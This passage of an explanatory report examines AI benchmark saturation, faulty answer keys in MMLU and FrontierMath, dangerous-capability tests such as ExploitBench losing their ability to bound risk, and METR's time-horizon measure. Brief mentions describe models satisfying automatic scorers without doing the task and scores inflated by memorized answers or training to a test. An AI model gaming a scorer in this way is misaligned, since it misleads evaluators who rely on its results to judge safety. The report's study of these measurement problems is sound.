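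The second calculation uses the ordinary standard error. The default index therefore gives a high saturation rating to a benchmark that separates its first and fifth models almost beyond doubt. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the full count would have let the largest ones dominate the results. When they tried the full count, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular lead is real.

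The labels can also understate saturation. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the default index is 0.92. With the full count, the index drops to 0.14, which counts as low saturation, even though a five-question lead at these scores is still not significant.

The formula doesn't include the second condition, closeness to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score in place of the ceiling, so the index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. For example, LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 even though its top scores are only about 79%.

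Some tests may have a real ceiling well below 100%. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the index to four types of task. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores, while most writing benchmarks were highly saturated with top scores well below 100%. Majumdar argues that a writing prompt doesn't determine which answer a reader will prefer, so no model can always match the preferred one. The data also fit ordinary stagnation, which better models would end.

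### What the survey of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues began with 190 benchmarks in 61 reports by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring rules, adequate leaderboards and repeated use, then added others to fill gaps, for a total of 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded each one's age, size, format, authorship and known faults.

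Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Some of the survey's scores are already out of date. Its best result for GPQA Diamond is 87.7%, but the top score in Vals AI's table had reached 95.5% by September 2026.

Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, affecting 42.9% of those less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age and size had the most consistent effects in a regression that included all the properties. Repeated use of a fixed test may encourage developers to optimize for it. The survey can't establish this as the cause, because older benchmarks have also been used to test more generations of better models.

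Larger benchmarks were less saturated, which makes sense because more items allow finer distinctions. But part of this result comes from how the index is calculated. With the same scores, a benchmark with 16 times as many items has half the standard error and therefore a lower index, even if its items are no better.

The evidence on design is weaker. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that expert curation helps. But the groups differed significantly in age, with crowdsourced benchmarks tending to be older, so the survey can't fully separate the effect of curation from that of age. Multilingual benchmarks also seemed more durable than English-only ones, but they were younger, at 33 months on average against 49. Benchmarks with documented faults were more saturated, but they were also much older, at 52 months against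 31, so people have had longer to find faults in them.

Private test sets made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had one, so the survey could have missed even a sizeable benefit. The comparison of 28 multiple-choice benchmarks with 31 free-form ones of similar age is sounder, and it also found no meaningful difference.

### MMLU and the errors in answer keys

MMLU, released in 2020, has multiple-choice questions on subjects from history and international law to genetics and astronomy. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-3 was the best model at 43.9%. Lee lists later scores of 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. The top score in this series rose 42.5 points from 2020 to GPT-4's release in 2023, then 3.8 points over the next two years. Companies then largely stopped reporting MMLU scores.

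About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so the practical ceiling is around 93%. If GPT-4.1 missed every faulty question, it answered about 96% of the sound ones correctly. The slowdown is therefore not evidence that models had stopped learning.

Faulty questions matter more as models improve. Suppose 65 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have wrong answer keys, so that a model loses a mark on each by answering correctly. A model that gets 80% of the other 935 right misses 187, and the faulty questions account for about a quarter of its lost marks. A model that gets 99% right misses only about nine, and the faulty questions account for nearly nine-tenths. A model that answers every question correctly scores 93.5%. To score higher, it has to give the same wrong answer as the key, either by luck, because it shares a misconception with the question's author, or because it memorized the key.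 Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect leaked answers rather than greater knowledge.

Real benchmarks show this concentration of errors. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on medical questions and found 107 (3.5%) that all twelve missed. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer, one that differed from the key. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the key to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions (61%), compared with 60 of the 445 questions (13%) on which the four leading models disagreed. No clinicians checked these judgements, and models trained on similar web pages can share a mistake, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

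A check of MMLU in December 2026 suggests that when models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is often wrong. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran twelve models on 5,406 of the benchmark's questions. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), the models' shared answer was correct in 61 of the 69 disputed cases. The 63 wrong keys are only 1.2% of the questions tested, but a search limited to disputed questions misses faults that caused no dispute.

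Programming benchmarks have an equivalent problem when their automatic tests reject working solutions. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified had this fault. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced four new benchmark reviews by Epoch AI in *The Epoch Brief*. The reviews graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed. Epoch AI lacked the information to reach a verdict on four others.

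### FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

Hard questions are especially difficult to check, because few people can solve them. FrontierMath's typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. When Elliot Glazer and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of it. As models improved, they also helped to expose its faults:

- In January 2026, Epoch AI found errors affecting two Tier 4 problems. One was in the automatic grader, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* names five model versions whose earlier solutions proved to be right.
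- In May, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid.
- On 12 June, Epoch AI released a second version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, this addressed errors in 42% of problems and left 338.

If a third of the original problems had fatal errors, a perfect model could have scored only about 67%. A chart that joins scores from the two versions would therefore combine gains from better mathematics with gains from better answer keys.

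Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) puts the best FrontierMath score at 94% by September. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that in the same month GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Every Tier 4 problem has now been solved at least once, but this is a best-of-many result that pools successes from different models and runs.

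Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a 2,500-question benchmark released in early 2025, stayed in the useful middle range for longer. The best model when the benchmark was released, o3-mini, scored 13.4%, and by April 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 led with 44.7%. In the survey by Akhtar and colleagues, the top five models spanned 11.4 points, giving an index of 0.22. That spread is almost nine standard errors on the full 2,500 questions.

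### When a test is too hard

A very hard benchmark can also fail to separate models because nearly all of them score zero, which is called a floor effect. Under the S-shaped formula from the previous section, a model whose ability is eight units below an item's difficulty has a 0.03% chance of solving it. If its ability rises by three units, its odds of success grow twentyfold, but its chance is still only 0.7%. On a test of 68 such items, the improved model would more likely than not still score zero, in which case the score would show none of the improvement.

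*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) and the other four models solved none, so the results don't rank those four. Astra's lead is also uncertain, because a model with a true success rate of 4% would still have about a 6% chance of solving none of the 68.

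The default saturation index for these five scores is 0.78, the same as for the models with 92% and 90% in the earlier example. Models have nearly solved that benchmark but have made little progress on this one, so the index is of little use without the scores themselves.

A benchmark can quickly go from too hard to too easy to tell models apart. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models took six months to go from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its base difficulty. A benchmark can also be nearly too easy for one system while it is still too hard for another. In October 2026, the best system tested on First Proof, a benchmark of research mathematics, solved nine of ten problems, while every submission from the system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 contained major errors (First Proof, 2026).

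### Losing evidence that a model is safe

Saturation is a particular problem for people who use tests to show that a model cannot do something dangerous, because their argument depends on the model failing. If a model can't complete the simpler steps of a cyberattack, it probably can't carry out the whole attack alone. Once it completes all of those steps, it may still be unable to carry out the attack, but the test no longer provides evidence that it can't.

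ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, reached its ceiling in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Astra's ability could be just above the level ExploitBench tests or far above it, since the score would be 100% either way. OpenAI also ran ExploitGym, where Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%, so that test could still measure improvement.

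Anthropic had run into the same problem in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 saturated the tests the company used to rule out its next level of risk in AI research. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and they said no. At about the same time, METR's suite of timed tasks was becoming unable to set an upper bound on models' abilities.

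Very hard tests don't restore the bound, because a model that fails to settle an open Erdős conjecture may still be able to do something harmful that is much easier. A useful test has to be no harder than the dangerous task, and the model has to fail it despite a serious attempt to bring out its best performance. For example, Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness understated what the model could do with a custom adapter.

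Regulators often can't update an official list of benchmarks as fast as the benchmarks become outdated. Akhtar and Reuel consider a saturated benchmark with known faults the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about a model's abilities is settled.

### Possible replacements

Testers can write new questions of the same kind. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen older vulnerabilities in training, so it built another version of ExploitBench using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. New questions reduce the advantage of memorization, but they don't leave more room for higher scores unless they are harder than the old ones. LiveBench's index was 0.99 despite its regular updates.

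Companies can also run trials in which people work with and without AI, survey experts, or bring in outside auditors with access to internal information. Trials can take months, and new models appear in the meantime. A developer's own staff have a stake in how they answer a survey, and outside experts may not know the newest systems well.

Unsolved problems can test models beyond what people already know, and their answers can't leak before someone finds them. But a list of the problems models have solved can't serve as a score, as Adamczewski and Bloom explain, drawing on a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. Announcements usually report successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance. Part of a solution may already exist in the literature, and different models rarely attempt the same problems. A fixed set of problems with a fixed budget,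 such as theirs, addresses all of these issues except overlap with the literature.

The number of problems attempted can considerably change how impressive a result looks. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000, so it produced results on about 9%. Full solutions made up 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the problems attempted. OpenAI's earlier announcement had given a rate of 45%.

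First Proof uses research problems that already have solutions, with a new batch for each round. This keeps the problems from being too hard, but grading takes a lot of expert time. In October, thirty experts met for two days to assess five systems' answers to ten problems. Comparisons between rounds are also rough. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model solved six or seven of ten problems in June. In October the best system solved nine, but the problems were different and the scoring rules had changed, with a new penalty for wrong answers. With only ten problems, a difference of two or three could easily be chance.

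Once the solution to an open problem is public, later models may learn it in training, so the problem allows a fair comparison only among models trained before then. Mathematics also covers only part of what safety tests need to measure. A model's record on unsolved conjectures is little help in judging whether it could guide someone through making a biological weapon.

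## Measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people

A score of 62% on a programming benchmark has no everyday meaning, because it depends on which tasks the designers chose. "Tasks that take an expert two hours" is easier to understand, because most readers know from experience roughly what a colleague can do in that time.

METR rates AI models in this way. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model should complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Five examples show the range:

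| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster by writing code for graphics chips |

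A common unit also lets researchers compare models whose abilities are too far apart for any single ordinary benchmark to measure both. Lee gives the example of GPT-2, at about two seconds, and GPT-5, at about three hours. When the tasks become too easy for new models, METR can add longer ones and keep the same unit. These advantages depend on whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI models.

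### From timed people to a horizon

METR first measures how long people take to do each task. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience and asks them to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. For the 2025 paper, it collected more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), not the ordinary average of two and a half. If METR has no reliable timings for a task, it uses an estimate.

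Each model then runs in a scaffold and attempts every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports six independent runs per task. An automatic scorer marks each run as a pass or a fail. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model satisfied the scorer without doing the task.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve from the earlier sections, to each model's results. A March 2026 research note by METR sets out the formula. With logarithms to base 2, the chance that a model completes a task is

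1/(1 + exp(−b(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

where t is the task's human time, H is the model's 50% horizon and b is the slope. If t equals H, the chance is 50%. Each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by b, and each halving raises them by b. A computer program finds the values of H and b that best fit the results. Similar tasks count for less, so a family of nine crossword-making tasks has the weight of three unrelated tasks. The method resembles item response theory, except that human working time, instead of the models' own results, determines how difficult each task is.

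Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1.386 takes 1.386/0.6 = 2.31 halvings of task length. Since 120/2^2.31 is about 24, the model's 80% horizon is about 24 minutes. The same curve gives it a 65% chance of success on one-hour tasks, 35% on four-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks.

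GPT-5 was close to this example. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original time horizons for it as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply a slope of just under 0.6. A steeper slope brings the two horizons closer together. If the slope were 1, a model with a two-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of 46 minutes.

For the two-hour model, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds, but little data would support such a figure. In a later note for METR, one of the 2025 paper's main authors estimated that measuring 99% horizons would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%, because otherwise even a perfect model might never reach 99%.

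### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

The hours in a two-hour horizon measure how long the task takes a person, not how long the model can work alone. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less.

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A second attempt therefore helps less than it would if every task had a 50% chance of success. In that case, it would raise the chance of at least one success from 50% to 75%. With GPT-5's split, and assuming even odds on the mixed third, the chance would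 rise only to about 58%.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed METR's public data on 26 models. In 83% of model-task pairs, the model's repeated runs either all passed or all failed. If the runs were independent, this should have happened in only about 60% of pairs.

A third mistake is to apply the horizon to all kinds of intellectual work. When METR used the same method in other fields, it found fairly similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because models had trouble reading the screen. Even within software, a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take two hours for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. An experienced employee can do much more in that time, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do an employee's full day of work. Most jobs also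 involve other people and results that no program can score.

Separate short tasks also do not add up to one long task. METR treats 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where fixing one problem reveals another that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

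A user can't hand over every task shorter than a model's time horizon, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, especially if mistakes are serious or hard to notice. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work automated. A better model may need help half as often, but its failures may be more complicated and take longer to fix.

### Results from March 2025 to November 2026

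In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported results for 13 models on 170 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. The chart of this trend became one of the best known in AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's test the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

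In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares the old and new results, including these 50% horizons in minutes:

| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

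The estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so progress looked faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 to 131 days. The older models had not changed, so this difference comes mainly from the choice of tasks and random variation between runs.

Models soon approached the limits of the new suite too. METR published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In March it corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, which lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and few nearly that long. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, the point where its curve crosses 50% depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the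 model's results.

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. METR used new, harder tasks to test abilities that matter for AI research and development. On the tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

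As a rough check, an increase from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. That is a little slower than the fitted trend. In January, METR had estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which is shorter than 3.6 months. But the tasks and models differ, so the comparison is not good evidence of a slowdown.

The models did worse on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers scored. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The article reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful. It also reports that newer models such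 as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile, but both suggest that the best designs are at most borderline useful.

Models are therefore improving at judgment too, but nobody can yet give a comparable doubling time for it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. METR needs to know how long a task takes people and have a clear rule for success before it can place the task on the horizon curve, and experts may disagree about whether a research idea succeeds.

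### Few long tasks and wide margins of error

The tasks in METR's suite take people anywhere from one second to 30 hours, so only a small part of the suite determines any one model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot* counted 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models at the time, and pointed out that one or two more successes would noticeably raise a model's horizon.

This effect was large for Claude Opus 4.6. Its horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the publicly available tasks, and most of the difference came from a few machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 passed four of these in 86% to 100% of its runs, while Opus 4.5 had passed them in 50% or fewer. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

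METR calculates margins of error by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks and runs from its data and refitting the curve to each sample. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is about 12 times the lower, or 3.6 doublings. At the current pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the interval covers 13 months of progress.

METR replies that readers should take these intervals seriously. It first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but wrote in its later note on limitations that the true horizon could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. METR also sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks affects both models. Adding more long tasks also narrows the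 intervals. When METR enlarged its task set in January, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

The shape of the curve causes another problem. METR altered Opus 4.6's data to show the model passing every task shorter than 15 minutes. These results were strictly better than the real ones, but the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, which moved its 50% point to a longer task length. Without them the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, but the lower estimates usually remain within the published intervals.

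### Errors in the human times

METR had timings from people for only five of the 31 long tasks in its January suite. The lengths of the other 26 were estimates. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of all 228 tasks lacked a valid measured time.

Both the timings and the estimates are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. Averaging across several people reduces the error, but the longest listed lengths are probably still too long on average, because a task is more likely to be listed among the longest if someone overestimated it. METR's attempt to correct for this lowered the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

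Leaving out unsuccessful attempts causes an error in the other direction. If someone works for six hours and fails, the task probably takes longer than six hours, but METR averaged only the times of successful attempts. It left out the failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much these problems matter. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

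An error that scales all the human times by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. Suppose the best horizon rises from one hour to eight, which is three doublings. If all the human times should be twice as long, the horizon rose from two hours to 16, which is also three doublings. The doubling time changes only if the size of that factor depends on the length of the task. If the one-hour times are right but the eight-hour tasks really take four hours, there were only two doublings, and the true doubling time is 50% longer.

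METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks seem shorter than they are and progress seem slower. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this. METR acknowledges that it may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025, because it has no human timings for most long tasks. It also argues that the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even sizeable errors have little effect on the long-run trend. This is a good defence of the trend since 2019, but a weaker one for the past two years, when all the progress has been on long tasks.

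### Unrepresentative tasks and people

METR's main tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. AI companies can train models on similar tasks, and *How to game the METR plot* argues that they do. It found that most of the tasks in the critical range were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, and that OpenAI had openly targeted both skills. Companies have other reasons to train these skills, but doing so could still make the time horizon grow faster than models' general ability to do software work.

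Kwa and colleagues looked for signs of this in 2025. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Among tasks that take people the same amount of time, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks, which suggests that models are less capable at messy work but are not improving at it more slowly. However, even the messier tasks were scored automatically, and the test could detect only large differences in the pace of improvement.

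Human time is also a poor guide to difficulty for some sets of tasks. In its SWE-Lancer benchmark, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance software jobs and a model's success on them, although better-paid jobs presumably take longer. METR has not explained this result. On tasks about understanding videos, METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success. A horizon means little in such cases, because longer tasks aren't reliably harder for a model.

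A task's measured difficulty also depends on who is timed. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's maintainers to solve some problems from METR's own software, so a task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The models' success on these problems was consistent with their time horizons only when METR used the contractors' times. METR therefore defines the horizon by how long a task takes skilled people who are new to the project. This makes the measure consistent, but a manager who compares it with the time an experienced team needs will overestimate what the model can do.

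### A flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

In METR's curve, each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026. They replaced the logarithm of human time in METR's formula with a curve that could be steep in some places and flat in others but could never fall. They used the same curve for all 26 models. In their fuller version, they also estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results, allowing for differences between tasks of the same length and for similarities within task families.

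They found that tasks that take people longer are steadily harder for AI over most of the range, but that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. A typical 20-minute task was only slightly harder for the models than a typical three-minute one. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

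To check that the flat stretch was not an accident of fitting, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. Their models were more accurate than a version of METR's straight-line method on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For some of these, the new 50% horizon was outside METR's original 95% interval.

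The finding does not overturn the trend. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than the corrected horizons were. METR's straight line seems to have measured ability well across the whole suite, even though the conversion to minutes was wrong in one region. Today's best models also have horizons far above 30 minutes.

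The result is more worrying for future tests, because difficulty might have another flat or steep stretch beyond the range of current tasks. If 100-hour tasks were hardly more difficult than 30-hour tasks, a small improvement in a model could raise its horizon from 30 hours to 100. Researchers would have to test models on many tasks in that range to distinguish such a jump from a large advance.

### Do month-long tasks exist?

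In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came only weeks later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published that March, Cotra (2026) didn't take that number literally, but gave more weight to the results behind it. Of 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November estimate of 27 hours was much closer to the original forecast, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

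Cotra then asked whether a horizon of several weeks would mean anything. A one-hour task such as debugging a failing test is hard to divide among people, because each step depends on the last. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, has recognizable parts, but they affect one another so much that one person will probably finish it fastest. In a month-long project such as building an online shop, one programmer can build the checkout while another builds the stock system. Projects that take years of work nearly always consist of smaller pieces rather than one long sequence of dependent steps.

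If this is right, a model doesn't need a one-year horizon to complete a one-year project. Once AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could divide up the work while others did the pieces and kept records. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because even well-organized projects benefit from people who understand the whole. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needed that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap to run and can keep doing tedious work, so they can do far more planning and documentation than human teams would tolerate.

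Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* argues against treating projects as collections of short tasks. It also points out that people who predict the full automation of software engineering define a "large project" loosely, with thresholds ranging from one month of work to 100 person-years or more. That is a factor of 1,200, or about ten doublings, which would take three years at the current pace.

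Cotra's colleague Tom Cunningham has proposed measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team needs instead of the time one person needs. Suppose a project consists of 40 separate pieces of 40 hours each. One person would need 1,600 hours, but a team of 40 could finish in 40 hours plus the time for coordination. A single idea that takes a mathematician a year to work out might take a team almost as long. Cotra notes that the two measures have been very similar on METR's tasks so far, since most are too short to divide. On longer tasks they could diverge quickly, and horizons in solo time might then rise sharply while horizons in team time kept growing at the old pace.

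There were already signs that time horizons differ between easily checked tasks and others. *AIs can now often do massive easy to verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimated that, as of March 2026, public models had a 50% horizon of between one month and several years on software tasks with easily checked results. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 on its broader suite was 12 hours. A commenter in the same discussion suggested measuring a task by the hours each person would need if any number of people could work on it, one after another or in parallel. By that definition, many huge but easily checked tasks have short horizons, because a large team whose members each know little about the project could finish them.

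Both alternatives are harder to measure than solo time, because METR would have to hire whole teams and the result would depend on how well they were organized. But anyone who reports a month-long horizon needs to include whether the work could be divided, because completing 100 small pieces is weaker evidence of a model's ability than keeping a month of connected decisions consistent.

### Difficulty tiers, job levels and rated demands

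Testers can also describe difficulty without time. FrontierMath sorts its problems into tiers, from advanced undergraduate mathematics in Tier 1 to research-level problems in Tier 4. A reader learns more from hearing that a model solved most of Tier 3 than from an overall percentage. But the tiers only rank problems, without measuring how much harder one tier is than the next, and they reflect what is hard for people, which can differ from what is hard for models.

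The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, grades cybersecurity tasks by job level, including apprentice, practitioner and expert. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 reported that leading models had an average success rate of about 50% on apprentice-level tasks, up from about 10% in early 2024. It also described the first model to complete an expert-level task, which usually requires more than ten years' experience.

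Job levels reflect the expertise a task requires, which working time can miss. An expert might need ten minutes for a task that a beginner could never do, and eight hours for one that is merely tedious. The tedious task is much harder when measured by time horizon, but the ten-minute task ranks higher by job level. This distinction helps in judging misuse, where the question is often whether AI gives unskilled people an ability that only specialists had. But a job title covers many skills, and a model that completes some expert tasks may fail at things every apprentice can do.

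*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025), the paper behind the ADELE project, measures difficulty in more detail. It rates each question from 0 to 5 and above on 18 scales, which cover demands such as reasoning, attention and specialist knowledge. A language model assigns the ratings from written rubrics. A tested model's ability on each scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, much like a 50% horizon.

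Such ratings can be quite different for two tasks that both take people two hours. One might require rare knowledge of chemistry and little reasoning, and the other a long chain of reasoning from familiar facts. A model's profile then helps to predict which one it will fail, whereas METR's curve gives both the same chance of success. The accuracy of the prediction depends on the rubrics and on the language model that applies them. The ratings are also harder to understand than hours of work, because a reader needs the rubric to know what level 4 in reasoning involves.

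## From test results to real work

A model can pass most of the tests in a programming benchmark and still be unable to do a programmer's job. How much the tests reveal about the job is a question of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) analyses this by splitting a benchmark into the phenomenon its designers want to measure, the task they set and the metric they use for scoring. In GSM8K, an older mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A model that remembers the answer therefore gets the mark without reasoning.

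### What a reader has to assume

Going from "this model scores 80% on the test" to "this model can do the job" takes at least six assumptions:

1. The model worked out its answers instead of remembering them.
2. Its developers did not train it so closely on this kind of test that the score rose without the wider skill.
3. The items are a fair sample of the job's tasks, including the awkward ones.
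4. The model will have similar instructions, tools and background information at work.
5. The scoring rule accepts what an employer or customer would accept, and nothing else.
6. Someone who can do each of the tasks separately can also do the whole job.

A false assumption usually makes the score too high as a guide to real work, but it can also make it too low. For example, many tests allow one attempt with no feedback, whereas at work a colleague can point out what needs fixing.

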